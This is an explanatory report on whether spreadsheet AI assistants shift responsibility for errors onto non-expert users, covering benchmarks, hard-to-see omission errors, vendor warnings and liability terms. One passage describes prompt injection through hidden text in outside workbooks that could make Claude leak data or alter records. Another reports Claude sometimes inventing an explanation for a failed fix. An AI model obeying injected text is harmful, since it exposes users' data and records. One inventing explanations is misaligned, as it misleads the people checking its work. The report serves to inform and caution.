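# Do AI assistants in spreadsheets shift responsibility for errors onto non-expert users?

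## What changes when an AI assistant works inside a spreadsheet?

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells. Some cells hold data, and others hold formulas, which calculate a value from other cells and update it whenever those cells change. A workbook is a file containing one or more spreadsheets, and organisations of every size use workbooks for budgets, forecasts and payrolls. Since 2023, software companies have been adding AI models to spreadsheet programs, so a user can describe a result in ordinary language and receive the formulas, charts or whole workbook that produce it. These spreadsheet assistants include Microsoft's Copilot in Excel, Google's Gemini in Sheets and Anthropic's Claude for Excel.

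AI assistants matter most to non-expert users, who lack the technical or subject knowledge to produce the analysis themselves. These users may be experts in something else. A nurse who asks for a staffing forecast is a non-expert user, and so is a statistician who asks for a tax model. Assistants make mistakes, and their vendors tell users to check the results. But a person who could not have written a formula may not be able to tell that it is wrong. Someone has to answer for the errors that get through, and the question is whether assistants have changed who that is.

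### From a request to a changed workbook

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a research version of Copilot in Excel. The user types a request into a chat pane beside the sheet. The model produces some visible reasoning, runs commands that read and edit cells, and finishes with a summary of what it found and changed. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* describes much the same sequence for the product itself, but adds that after editing, Copilot checks whether the results match what the user wanted. The work therefore gets some checking before the user looks at it, though by the same system that did it.

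A language model takes in a sequence of text, so an assistant must first convert the two-dimensional spreadsheet into one. The large vendors mostly do not publish how they do this, but Cheng (2026), in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*, explains how one smaller commercial assistant does it. In Cheng's example, the sheet lists 909 sales, with columns for product, date, unit price, quantity and total price, and the user wants a formula that lists every product whose total quantity exceeds 10. The software sends the model the request and prompts it to select the relevant parts of the sheet. In the simple version, the model selects the whole table, the software sends every value as one long list, and the model generates a formula. This often goes wrong because finding a cell such as row 10, column 2 in a long list requires counting separators exactly,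 which language models do badly.

Cheng's improved version first sends the model a summary that gives each column's position and data type, any formula that repeats down it, and a few values from its top and bottom. In 50 test cases run on a model from April 2025, the simple method failed at least once in three attempts on 22. With the summary, the model got 16 of those 22 right every time. In the sales example the summary alone is enough, so the model writes a formula for 909 rows after receiving only a few values from each column. If somebody had misspelled a product name in row 400, the formula would count it as a separate product, and the summary would not show the error.

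The returned formula nests five functions. SUMIFS adds up the quantities for one product, LAMBDA and BYROW repeat that for each product, UNIQUE supplies the list of products without duplicates, and FILTER keeps the ones above 10. Cheng notes that a user would previously have written formulas by hand or built a pivot table, a built-in Excel tool for grouping and totalling rows. Someone who would have used the pivot table now has a formula in their workbook that they may not be able to read. The formula also covers only rows 2 to 910, so it would omit a sale that a colleague enters in row 911, without warning.

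How much there is to check depends on the job. The sample requests in Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* cover the range:

- "What assumptions drive the revenue forecast in Q3?" This produces an answer in the chat pane, with links to the cells it cites. The workbook stays as it was.
- "Create a VLOOKUP that pulls price from the rate table." This adds a formula that looks up a value in a table. The user has one calculation to inspect, even if it then fills a whole column.
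- "Build a three-statement model for a SaaS company." This asks for a linked income statement, balance sheet and cash-flow statement for a business that sells software subscriptions. Most of the assumptions in it will be ones the user never stated.

Claude for Excel highlights the cells it changes, adds explanatory comments, and can log its actions in a separate tab if the user turns that on. In Copilot, chat mode does not change the workbook, plan mode proposes steps for the user to approve, and edit mode, the default, changes the file directly.

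Whole-workbook editing produces a lot of material quickly. Kumar and colleagues had 24 people try their agent on everyday tasks, including making a personal budget. Participants spent about nine minutes on a task, and with the ordinary editing agent, the median budget workbook contained 10.5 tables. That figure is rough because only about half a dozen people did the budget task with that agent.

### Spreadsheets before the assistants

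Many spreadsheets were not carefully tested even before AI assistants arrived. A formula is a small program, and most people who write formulas never trained as programmers. *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016) calls spreadsheets the "classic" example of programs that end users make for themselves, and describes these users as experts in their own field who typically have no background in computer science. *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design* (Shaw, 2024) reports an estimate that 80 million people used computers at work in 2005, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers.

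Professional programmers make mistakes at about the same rate as everybody else, and they deal with this by testing. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) cites a review of 84 software projects in which testing took between 27% and 34% of all development resources. For spreadsheets, Panko writes, every study since the 1980s has found detailed inspection to be rare. *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2008) analysed survey answers from 1,597 users, many of them business-school graduates. Only 24% always tested their spreadsheets and 17% never did. Among the least experienced users, 8% always tested and 41% never did. The most common way of evaluating a spreadsheet was "use common sense". Four out of five respondents normally worked alone, so most of these spreadsheets probably had no second reader.

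The usual measure of spreadsheet error is the cell error rate, the share of calculating cells that are wrong. Estimates mostly fall between 1% and 5%. Across 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people built spreadsheets on their own, Panko reports an average of 3.9%. The risk of a wrong result grows when formulas feed into one another. If each formula has a probability *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a chain of *n* formulas is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At a cell error rate of 1%, a result that depends on 25 formulas has a 22% chance of at least one error among them, and a result that depends on 100 has a 63% chance. At 3.9%, the figures are 63% and 98%. Panko also collects 85 intensive inspections of spreadsheets in real use, most of them by commercial auditors, which found errors in 94%.

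Experience with spreadsheets reduces errors less than one would hope. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes a study in which Panko and Sprague compared undergraduates, MBA students with little or no experience building spreadsheets, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience. The three groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

One reason not to read these numbers as a catastrophe is that many errors have no effect. Powell, Lawson and Baker had earlier found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells in 50 working spreadsheets. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), they audited 25 more and went through each suspected error with the person who had built the sheet. Nine had no errors. The other 16 had 117 between them, of which 47 made no difference to any result, often because the wrong cell happened to hold the same value as the right one. The largest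 error, though, exceeded $100 million.

The second reason is that the rate depends on what is counted. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) raises the question of whether published figures refer to all cells, cells with formulas, or unique formulas, since one formula copied down a column can fill thousands of cells. The spreadsheets it examines have 3,000 to 150,000 formula cells but only 35 to 350 unique formulas, so one wrong formula could fill a tiny share of such a workbook or most of it.

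The best record of what happens when spreadsheet errors aren't caught is a list of "horror stories" that the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group has kept for two decades. Thorne and Collins (2026) cleaned and classified the list in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, leaving 121 public incidents from 1995 to 2026. Of these, 71 were ordinary mistakes: 35 in formulas or logic, 19 in typing in data, and 17 in moving or rearranging it. The rest include fraud, accidental disclosure of hidden data, and files that outgrew the program's limits.

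The oldest case is a typical spreadsheet error. In January 1995, a tax accountant estimating the year's dividend for Fidelity's Magellan fund left out the minus sign when entering the fund's $1.3 billion net capital loss. This put the estimated payout off by about $2.6 billion, and the fund had to write to its shareholders to withdraw a dividend it had promised them.

A list like this cannot show how common any type of error is. It includes only incidents that were bad enough to report and traceable to a spreadsheet, so it omits errors that people caught in time, corrected quietly or never noticed. It also doesn't count the spreadsheets that worked. Even the apparent growth, from 16 cases before 2010 to 42 since 2020, is hard to interpret, because Thorne and Collins searched for recent incidents and added 28 from mid-2024 onwards. The list does show that the same mundane mistakes occur in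 every period, including at institutions with plenty of money to prevent them.

### A formula the user did not write

People who write their own formulas at least know what they meant to calculate. They may refer to the wrong column, but they have decided to add those numbers, leave out the blanks, or treat a refund as a negative sale. When an assistant writes the formula, many of these choices come from the model's output, and the user accepts the result.

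Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, argue that this is a bigger problem in spreadsheets than in other software. A programmer's code is separate from the application it runs, but in a spreadsheet the agent's decisions go straight into the cells of a file that the user owns and has to defend. They compared an ordinary agent with one that paused to explain each step, using 16 people who all had some experience of Excel. The finished work was about equally good either way. But when asked to explain what the agent had done and why, participants made an average of 2.9 substantive points after using the ordinary agent and 4.4 after using the one that paused. One participant called the ordinary agent "some black box model". People with less experience probably wouldn't have understood more.

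Even before AI assistants, users did not always understand their spreadsheets. Almost a quarter of the respondents to the survey by Baker and colleagues usually started by borrowing a design from another spreadsheet, and Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people struggle to understand sheets that somebody else made. But an inherited spreadsheet usually had an author, who might still be a colleague. When an AI assistant makes a workbook, the user starts with a sheet they didn't make, and no colleague remembers why it works the way it does.

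Thorne and Collins expect the pattern of errors to change when AI writes spreadsheets instead of people. AI may reduce small slips, such as mistyped syntax or miscopied numbers. But if it generates a wrong formula, the same error may appear everywhere the workbook uses that formula. An assistant copying Fidelity's figures from a ledger would probably not have dropped a single minus sign, but if it had misread how the ledger marked losses, it could have recorded every loss as a gain.

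This is a forecast based on earlier tests of language models, not on the 121 incidents, and it doesn't show how often current assistants go wrong. People also copied bad formulas down columns before AI assistants existed. The forecast still seems plausible, and it is worrying because auditors often find a mistake by noticing that it looks odd. Powell and colleagues began each audit by using a software map of the sheet to look for cells that broke the pattern. They would find no such cell in a column where every formula had the same error.

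### What "responsibility" means here, and what would count as a shift

Suppose an office manager asks an assistant for a cash forecast and misses a wrong formula in it, so the firm borrows too little. Responsibility for the error could mean at least three things. The duty to check is the task of finding errors before anyone uses the forecast. Blame is moral criticism, whether or not it is deserved. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for a loss or bear a penalty. Each can fall on a different party. The office manager may have had the duty to check, the finance director may get the blame for never asking whether anyone had checked, and the firm may owe money to the supplier it could not pay.

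Even before AI assistants, the penalty for a spreadsheet error might fall on an organisation and the blame on someone at the top of it or much more junior. Among the incidents that Thorne and Collins list, Credit Suisse paid a £5.6 million fine in a case about over-reliance on complex trading spreadsheets. A £4.3 million spreadsheet error led a chief executive to resign. The headline on a $15 million mistake from 2009 reports that the representative involved no longer worked for the company. Thorne and Collins object to explaining such incidents as "human error", because the phrase describes the immediate mistake and leaves out the conditions in which nobody caught it.

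Before AI assistants, the user or the employer already answered for the spreadsheet. The software company supplied the grid and the functions, and someone else wrote the formula. If the user or employer still answers for the result when an assistant is added, that alone is not a shift. Responsibility shifts onto a non-expert user when that person takes on a duty of checking, or blame or liability, that would have fallen on someone else without the assistant.

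When an office manager uses an AI assistant to make a forecast, whether responsibility for errors shifts depends on who would otherwise have done the work. If the manager would have made a cruder forecast by hand, they would have been responsible for that one too, so the assistant changes their chances of finding the errors but not who is supposed to find them. If an accountant would have made it, responsibility has clearly shifted, because the duty to check has passed from someone who could probably do it to someone who perhaps cannot. Often, though, nobody would have made the forecast. Then no responsibility has moved from one person to another, but the manager has acquired a new one, for something they may not understand.

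The vendor's role has also changed, because it now supplies formulas as well as the spreadsheet software. Even if the user is still the one held responsible for mistakes, some of those mistakes may now be the vendor's.

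## How often are spreadsheet assistants wrong, and which errors are hard to see?

How often spreadsheet assistants are wrong depends mostly on the task. The better ones now seldom fail on short questions like those people post in Excel forums. GPT for Work tested the add-in it sells, GPT for Excel, on 400 such questions, each with the original poster's workbook. *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reports that, by the company's own count, 370 answers were correct, 19 debatable and 11 wrong.

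These questions come from SpreadsheetBench, a public test of 912 questions introduced in 2024. Google reports that Gemini in Sheets answers 70.48% of the full set correctly, and says this "nears human expert ability". If so, either human experts also fail many of these questions or some of the reference answers are wrong.

Assistants were less reliable in mid-2025. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) introduced a set of tests called FLARE and found that models handled simple formulas well but often produced "plausible yet incorrect outputs" on tasks with several steps. One task, which researchers have long given to people, was to price a wall from a written brief. Sixteen models correctly bid £1,934.40 for a wall in Welsh granite. Mistral's model and an old version of GPT-4 both bid £2,683.20, which is 39% too high, but someone who isn't a builder would have no reason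 to doubt that figure.

### Whole workbooks

Assistants do much worse when a job involves a whole workbook. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 321 tasks that financial experts created from real company reports and filings. The average workbook has about 12 worksheets, and the average task requires changes to almost 600 cells. The researchers graded charts point by point, but they counted any other task as done only if every cell in the finished workbook matched the experts' version.

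The best of eight models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 34.9%. The official SpreadsheetBench leaderboard dates that result to March 2026, and it is already out of date. By September, an agent for the Chinese office suite WPS had reached 50.9%, as the journalist Zhang Zhifeng (2026) reported in *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？*

A failed workbook can still be mostly right. On the 100 financial modelling tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 got an average of 89.7% of the required cells right but completed only 34 workbooks without a mistake. Since those 34 had every required cell right, the other 66 averaged about 84%. A user who checked five required cells at random in one of those 66 workbooks, and could recognise an error in any of them, would still have at least a 40% chance of finding nothing wrong.

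Zhu and colleagues compared calculated values, so one wrong formula also makes every cell that depends on it count as wrong. That 84% is therefore not comparable to the cell error rate of 1% to 5% for people.

Most of these scores are for models running in the researchers' own software. Zhu and colleagues also had people try four commercial products on 30 of the tasks, giving each product only the instructions and the file. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4%, and none of the products beat the leading models. Thirty tasks are too few to rank products, but the result gives no reason to think the products make up for the models' mistakes.

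Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the 172 tasks in *Finch* from messier material, including emails and successive versions of spreadsheets from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and files from financial institutions and governments. Many of the tasks combine several jobs, such as importing data, calculating something from it and drawing a chart. Human graders passed a result if it did what the instructions required, without critical errors, omissions or unintended changes, even if it did not match a model answer cell for cell.

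On *Finch*, OpenAI's GPT 5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of the pieces of work it was given. It passed 44.3% of those with one or two tasks and 23.5% of those with more than two, a drop that Dong and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from step to step. *MBABench* (2026), a test of building finance workbooks from high-level instructions, also found that performance declined markedly as tasks got harder. Of all these tests, *Finch* is probably the closest to ordinary finance work, though its GPT 5.1 Pro results are for a model that is now about a year old.

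The closest evidence on how well people would do these tasks comes from how Zhu and colleagues checked them. Two experts who had not written a task each solved it independently, and the team revised the task until everyone's solutions agreed, which took at most three rounds. Competent people can evidently do this work, but the procedure doesn't show how often they would get it right the first time.

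### Questions about a workbook somebody else made

A user may only want an answer from a workbook, without changing it. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests how well models do this. Garre, Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models. Their test has 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, including construction, healthcare, insurance and law, and covers a wider range of work than most earlier tests. BlueFin, for example, which Kundurthy, Na and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026, is about building, editing and querying finance workbooks.

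Each professional wrote a request as they would put it to a colleague, and prepared the workbook or data file it refers to. The files contain 2.18 million filled cells in total, though the median file has about 3,600. Each request has a list of yes-or-no criteria for a good answer, with 791 criteria across all requests. Some require the answer to include a particular fact. Others require a list to be complete, require it to have no wrong items, or rule out a likely mistake, such as giving an amount in the wrong currency.

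Garre and colleagues tested 20 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Each configuration had five attempts at every request, with up to an hour per attempt and software for reading the file. A separate AI model, which could also open the file, graded the written answers. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion, and a configuration's score is its average pass rate over the 70 requests.

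Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 38.3%, with a standard error of up to 5.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.1%. The median score was 19.3%.

The all-or-nothing rule accounts for a good part of this. A request has about 11 criteria on average. If a model met each one independently with probability *p*, it would pass with probability *p*¹¹, so a pass rate of 38.3% would correspond to a *p* of about 0.92. Real criteria aren't independent, but this rough calculation shows how a model can meet most criteria and still fail most requests. Whether the rule is too harsh depends on what the user does next. For example, a list of products cleared for sale is not much use if it includes one that hasn't been cleared.

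The bigger reason not to treat 38.3% as an everyday success rate is that Garre and colleagues used only requests based on work that leading AI models had already failed to do for the people writing the requests. The test therefore left out work that the models did well. GDP.xlsx is useful for studying how assistants fail, but it should not be used to estimate how often they fail.

The scores will also soon be out of date. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was one of the best models available in the spring. In November 2026, Surge AI announced that a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, had taken the lead on GDP.xlsx.

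Another difficulty for non-expert users is that hard requests don't always look hard. Of the 70 requests, 58 never use the word "tab" or "sheet". One is simply a question about the location and number of a power cabinet, with a note that the number should start with "+MDY". The right cabinet's label appears only in a diagram pasted onto a worksheet. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered with a different cabinet from the workbook, whose number also started with "+MDY". Anyone using the note to check the answer would have accepted it.

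### Six tenancies out of nine

In another request, a user with a workbook of rental properties asked for a table of tenancies where a rent discount was ending or the tenant had a usable break, meaning a right to end the lease early. A model called Muse Spark 1.3 correctly listed six tenancies but missed three more that qualified only because of a break. The workbook recorded those breaks on a separate tab called BreakClauses, where a filter hid one of them.

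Two standard measures describe the result:

- Precision is the share of listed items that belong on the list. Here it is 6/6, or 100%.
- Recall is the share of items belonging on the list that the answer includes. Here it is 6/9, or about 67%.

Suppose a property manager checks this table carefully, looking up each tenancy in the workbook to confirm that its discount is ending. They find no mistakes in the six rows, but this check tests only precision, so it can't reveal that three qualifying tenancies are missing. To test recall, the manager would need to know that there should be nine rows, which the table doesn't show. They would have to search the workbook for qualifying tenancies, which is the job they gave to the assistant.

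This is an omission error, because everything in the answer is right but some things that belong in it are missing. The one clue in the rent table was that every tenancy listed met the request's discount condition, although a tenancy could also qualify through a break alone. A careful reader might have wondered why none did, and would then have known from the name of the BreakClauses tab where to look.

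Other omissions give users fewer clues that something is missing. One request was for the codes in a medical data dictionary that identify patients who are housebound or have arthritis. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra gave the arthritis fields and three of the eight housebound codes, all with the right values. For the housebound codes, precision was 3/3 and recall was 3/8. Because the response covered both conditions, neither appeared to have been overlooked.

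An assistant can also wrongly report that a workbook lacks information. In a workbook for tracking certifications, two products looked equally ready on the main status sheet, but a pending certification was acceptable only if a particular party was handling it. GPT 6 Astra recommended both products and added that the workbook did not identify who was handling the certification. Another tab contained this information and showed that only one product was cleared.

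Wrongly telling a user that the workbook lacks a fact seems worse than saying nothing, because the user then has less reason to look for it, and admitting ignorance usually makes an answer seem more careful. The user can't simply disbelieve such statements either. In 14 of the 70 requests, a good answer has to point out that a figure in the request is wrong or that the file can't answer part of it.

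Garre and colleagues examined only four failed attempts in detail, so their paper does not establish what share of all failures were omissions. But an omission was possible in many of the requests, since 48 of the 70 have a criterion that requires a complete list.

### What the user sees when something is wrong

Zhu and colleagues used an AI tool to sort Claude Opus 4.6's failures by cause. The most common causes were that the model had not looked at enough of the workbook or had chosen the wrong cells to change. For a person checking the result, however, the cause of an error matters less than how it appears on the sheet. The errors fall into five groups by appearance, and some are far easier to notice than others.

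Errors that produce an **error code** are the easiest to see, because users can tell that the formula has failed without understanding it. Excel displays #REF! in place of a number when a formula refers to a cell that no longer exists, and #NUM! when a calculation has no valid result.

Errors that are easy to see can still be hard to fix. Among the ten kinds of planted error in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, formulas that displayed error codes were the hardest for models to repair, and the best model corrected only about 22% of the affected cells. Stirk (2026), in *Using the Claude add-in for Excel*, had similar trouble with circular references, where a formula depends on its own result. Claude sometimes failed to remove them and in a few cases invented an explanation. Stirk was still trying to understand one of its "improvements" when the article was published. If users can't follow a repair, it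 may have replaced a visible error with one they can't see.

**Typed-in numbers** appear where there should be a formula. The number may be correct when the assistant enters it, but it becomes wrong if somebody later changes an input, because the cell doesn't update.

*AI in Excel* (2026), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, includes an example from Ian Schnoor, who runs the Financial Modeling Institute. He wanted a single formula to tidy up 1,000 rows of data, but the assistant wrote 1,000 different formulas, each with fixed numbers inside it. A non-expert could learn to spot a bare number by clicking on its cell. Fixed numbers inside a formula are harder to check, because some of them belong there. When Stirk asked Claude to find such numbers in a workbook, it found only one, a conversion from a yearly to a monthly interest rate that Stirk thought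 acceptable. Stirk concluded that the model applies its own assumptions unless users specify which exceptions they would accept.

**Plausible but wrong formulas** produce numbers of about the right size, and the formulas may look right too. In a banking workbook from *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill in several groups of empty cells. It calculated book value per share by the textbook method, dividing total equity by the number of shares. But its cell references didn't match the rows where the workbook kept those figures, and only 4.1% of the required cells came out right. To find the mistake, a checker who knew the textbook definition would still have had to follow each reference to its cell.

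Errors are harder to see in long formulas. Schnoor recalls a webcast with two other spreadsheet specialists in which an assistant produced two very long lines of formula. It took the three of them a while to work out what it did.

**Wrong assumptions** can go unnoticed even when someone checks every cell, because the formula does what its author intended. One of Thorne's FLARE tasks involves a banking convention that treats every month as 30 days and every year as 360. For a loan of £100,000 at 5% a year, January's interest is £416.67 under that convention (£100,000 × 0.05 × 30/360) and £424.66 when counting actual days (£100,000 × 0.05 × 31/365). Both formulas are sound, and only the loan agreement can show which is right.

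A vague request leaves more of these choices to the assistant. Stirk found that asking Claude to "create a financial model" usually produced a simple income statement, with no balance sheet or cash-flow statement. An accountant would notice the omissions at once, but someone who didn't know to expect those statements might think the model was finished.

**Omissions** are the hardest to see, because there is no cell to click on. The three missing tenancies don't produce an error code, and a formula that correctly adds up the six listed rents will give a believable total.

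These groups overlap, and an accountant may easily find an error that a nurse would miss. Schnoor's and Stirk's examples are anecdotes from around the start of 2026, and current products may make some of these mistakes less often. But better models won't necessarily make the remaining errors easier to see. If assistants stop producing broken formulas sooner than they stop overlooking tabs, a larger share of their mistakes will leave no visible sign in the sheet.

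One easy check is to repeat the request. Schnoor says that an assistant given the same problem three times will produce three different solutions, of which one may be right, one wrong and one needlessly complicated. If the answers differ, the user knows that something needs attention but still has to decide which version to believe. Matching answers are weaker evidence of correctness than they seem. In Thorne's wall test, two models from different companies gave the same wrong price, to the penny.

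## What do vendors tell users to check, and what do their contracts say?

The main vendors all warn that their assistants make mistakes, but they differ in what they ask users to check. Microsoft tells people to "review, edit, and verify" anything Copilot in Excel creates before they rely on it. Anthropic asks users of Claude for Excel to review every change before finishing their work and to make sure the results match their organisation's methods. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* tells users to review formulas, calculations, citations and changed cells. Google warns users of Gemini in Sheets that suggestions may be inaccurate, but it doesn't tell them to review the output, and it marks looking at the steps of an analysis as optional.

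| Assistant | Uses the vendor advises against | Built-in help with checking | Record for the employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's Copilot in Excel | Decisions in sensitive areas such as finance, law and medicine | Plan mode, undo, earlier versions of the file | Help page mentions none |
| Anthropic's Claude for Excel | Client work without human review; audit-critical calculations without verification; replacing the user's financial judgement; highly sensitive data without proper controls | Highlighted changes with comments, links to cited cells, optional log tab, warning before overwriting data, undo | Enterprise plan only |
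| OpenAI's ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets | Treating output as financial, legal or tax advice | Citations; on request, a plan before editing and a list of changes afterwards | Prompts and responses, through a compliance tool for administrators |
| Google's Gemini in Sheets | Relying on output as medical, legal, financial or other professional advice | Preview of an action, analysis steps, the code behind an answer, undo | Help page mentions none |

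Most of the built-in help shows what the assistant did, which may be enough for simple edits. If Gemini's preview card shows that it will delete every row marked "archived", anybody can tell whether they wanted that. With a formula, a highlight takes users to the right cell, but they still have to know whether the formula is correct. Undo only helps someone who has already noticed a problem, and Gemini's undo button lasts only until the user makes another change.

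None of these features identifies rows that the assistant left out. Of the four help pages, only OpenAI's warns that output may be incomplete, but the four things it tells users to review are all in the output, so reviewing them would not have revealed the three missing tenancies.

Anthropic also expects users to decide which workbooks are safe to open. A file from outside the organisation may contain hidden text that Claude mistakes for an instruction from the user, an attack known as prompt injection. In Anthropic's tests, such text could sometimes make Claude leak sensitive information or alter financial records. The company therefore tells people not to use the product with untrusted files, including downloaded templates and data imports. A pop-up also asks for approval when Claude uses certain functions, such as INDIRECT, which turns text into a cell reference. An experienced user might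 see why an unexpected INDIRECT is suspicious, but a non-expert will probably click "approve" because it seems to be part of making the budget they asked for.

### Who keeps a record

If someone finds an error months later, the employer will want to know what the user asked for and what the assistant did. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can send a full record of Claude for Excel's activity to their own monitoring system. Team plan customers and individual subscribers don't have this option, and their chat history stays in the user's browser, where clearing the browser's data deletes it. Enterprise customers still have to set up the monitoring system themselves, because the product does not appear in Anthropic's standard audit logs.

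Gemini's conversation history in Sheets disappears when the user reloads the browser or closes the spreadsheet. The help pages for Gemini and Copilot don't mention a record of conversations for employers, though Google's and Microsoft's wider business services may keep one.

Whether there is a record of the conversation affects who gets blamed for an error. Suppose an office manager asked for a forecast that included refunds, and the assistant left them out. The manager would need the record to show that the request was right, because the workbook contains only the error and the manager's name. Claude's log tab would help if someone had turned it on before the mistake.

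### The function that Microsoft withdrew

Microsoft's most specific warning was about COPILOT, a worksheet function that it previewed in August 2025 and that no longer exists. Users typed it into a cell, as they would SUM or AVERAGE. The function sent a prompt and some cells to a language model and put the reply in the grid. For example, =COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100) would label each comment in a column of customer feedback as positive or negative.

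During the preview, Microsoft advised against using the function for numerical calculations and told people to use ordinary Excel formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". It also advised against using the function to look up data in the workbook, or for financial reporting, legal documents and other high-stakes work. The language model produced each answer, so the same cell could show a different result when Excel recalculated it.

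According to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, only members of two preview programmes ever had access to the function, and its withdrawal date is 14 September 2026. Old workbooks keep the results they had calculated, but a cell that recalculates now shows a #NAME? error. Someone who inherits one of these workbooks may not realise that a language model produced the labels until they turn into errors.

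Microsoft now directs users of the old function to the Copilot pane, a separate and current product. The pane can write ordinary formulas, which Excel then calculates, so the old advice against numerical calculations doesn't apply to it. A formula from the pane may be wrong, but it will give the same result from the same data each time.

The old warning was better than the pane's in one respect, because it named particular tasks and gave alternatives: SUM for adding up and XLOOKUP for finding a value in a table. The pane's warning about decisions in finance covers a large part of what people do in Excel and offers no alternative.

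### What the marketing promises

Microsoft says on a marketing page for AI in Excel that Copilot is easy to use "even if you're not an Excel expert". It recommends Copilot for financial forecasts, budget analysis and evaluating investments, and one of the page's five tips is "Don't shy away from complex tasks". Microsoft also lists better accuracy as a benefit, on the grounds that people often introduce errors by accident.

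This is hard to reconcile with the help page's advice to avoid Copilot for decisions in finance, even if Microsoft only means that people shouldn't let Copilot make the final choice. People mostly make financial forecasts in order to decide something, and they evaluate investments for the same reason.

The last of the five tips does ask users to check whether each result "matches what you were looking for". They can then correct any problem with a new prompt. Checking for a match is much weaker than verifying that the result is correct. A user who wanted a cash forecast and got a neat table of monthly balances has what they were looking for, even if the balances are wrong.

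The other vendors also recommend their products for work that their warnings seem to cover. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is not a financial adviser, but gives it built-in instructions for financial modelling. Google tells people not to rely on Gemini for financial advice, but suggests asking it to choose "the best portfolio of projects" for a company's capital budget. Anthropic is the most consistent of the four. It describes Claude for Excel as a tool for professionals who already work extensively with spreadsheets, though anyone with a paid individual plan can install it. In its warnings, Anthropic mostly asks for human review of financial work and does not rule the work out.

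The Next Web (2026) pointed out the same contrast between Microsoft's promises to "transform the way you work" and a clause in its consumer terms that describes Copilot as entertainment. That clause doesn't generally apply to businesses, whose contracts are quite different.

### What businesses agree to

A company that buys an assistant for its staff normally buys it under business terms. Anthropic applies its commercial terms to the Team and Enterprise plans, and its consumer terms to the Free, Pro and Max plans.

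Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* makes the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". The customer here is the employer, not the employee who types the request. The employer must also tell its users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them independently. The terms don't require the employer to assign the checking to someone able to do it.

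Anthropic gives no warranty (an enforceable promise about quality) that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". Under the contract, neither side can recover lost profits, revenue or business from the other, and any other damages are capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits apply even in cases of negligence.

Suppose a firm pays $30 a month for each of ten employees, and a wrong formula in a cash forecast costs it $500,000. Under these terms, it could recover at most $3,600, and nothing for lost profits. Whether a court would enforce such a limit depends on the country and the facts of the case.

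The cap has one large exception, for indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's costs if a third party makes a claim against them. Anthropic's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims. For example, if another company sues the customer because Claude's output infringed its copyright, Anthropic will defend the case and pay the judgment, subject to some conditions. Anthropic has not promised to do this if a lender sues the customer because Claude's forecast was wrong.

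Microsoft makes the same distinction in the terms for its business online services. Its Customer Copyright Commitment protects customers against intellectual property claims over the output of its AI services, but it doesn't cover wrong answers. To qualify, customers must leave the safety systems on and meet other conditions. Each customer's licensing agreement sets the limits on Microsoft's liability.

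Microsoft's terms have a separate rule for "high-risk use", where an error could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. Customers take on the risk of such use and must cover Microsoft's costs if someone brings a claim over it, even one alleging that Microsoft was negligent. The rule would probably cover a hospital that calculated drug doses in a workbook made by Copilot. It would not cover a firm that ran out of cash because of a bad forecast, since that loss is purely financial.

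These terms have since changed. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records that on 15 November the company "clarified" its rules on responsible use of AI output, but the entry doesn't give the new wording.

### What individuals agree to

People who subscribe for themselves get less protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tells them not to rely on any output without independently confirming that it is accurate. The terms also cap Anthropic's total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous six months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120.

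Individual subscribers promise to cover Anthropic's losses from claims related to their use of the service, while Anthropic doesn't promise to defend them against copyright claims. If a freelance bookkeeper used Claude to prepare a client's accounts and the client sued Anthropic over an error, the terms as written could require the bookkeeper to pay Anthropic's legal costs. A business under the commercial terms makes a narrower promise, covering claims about the data it supplied and its breaches of certain rules.

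Anthropic's terms say individual subscribers may not rely on Claude to buy or sell securities, or to give or receive advice about financial products. Yet Claude for Excel is available on the Pro and Max plans, and Anthropic's sample requests for it include a model of a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money. Building the model is allowed, but a subscriber who relied on it to buy the company's shares would seem to be breaking the terms.

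The choice of subscription therefore matters at work. If an employer buys a Team plan, the contract is between the employer and Anthropic. If an employee signs up for Pro on their own and uses it to work on the company's budget, the employee has agreed to use it at their own risk and to indemnify Anthropic, so they may have taken on a personal legal obligation for their employer's workbook.

ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* reports a similar warning in OpenAI's terms, under which users agree not to treat output as their only source of factual information or as professional advice.

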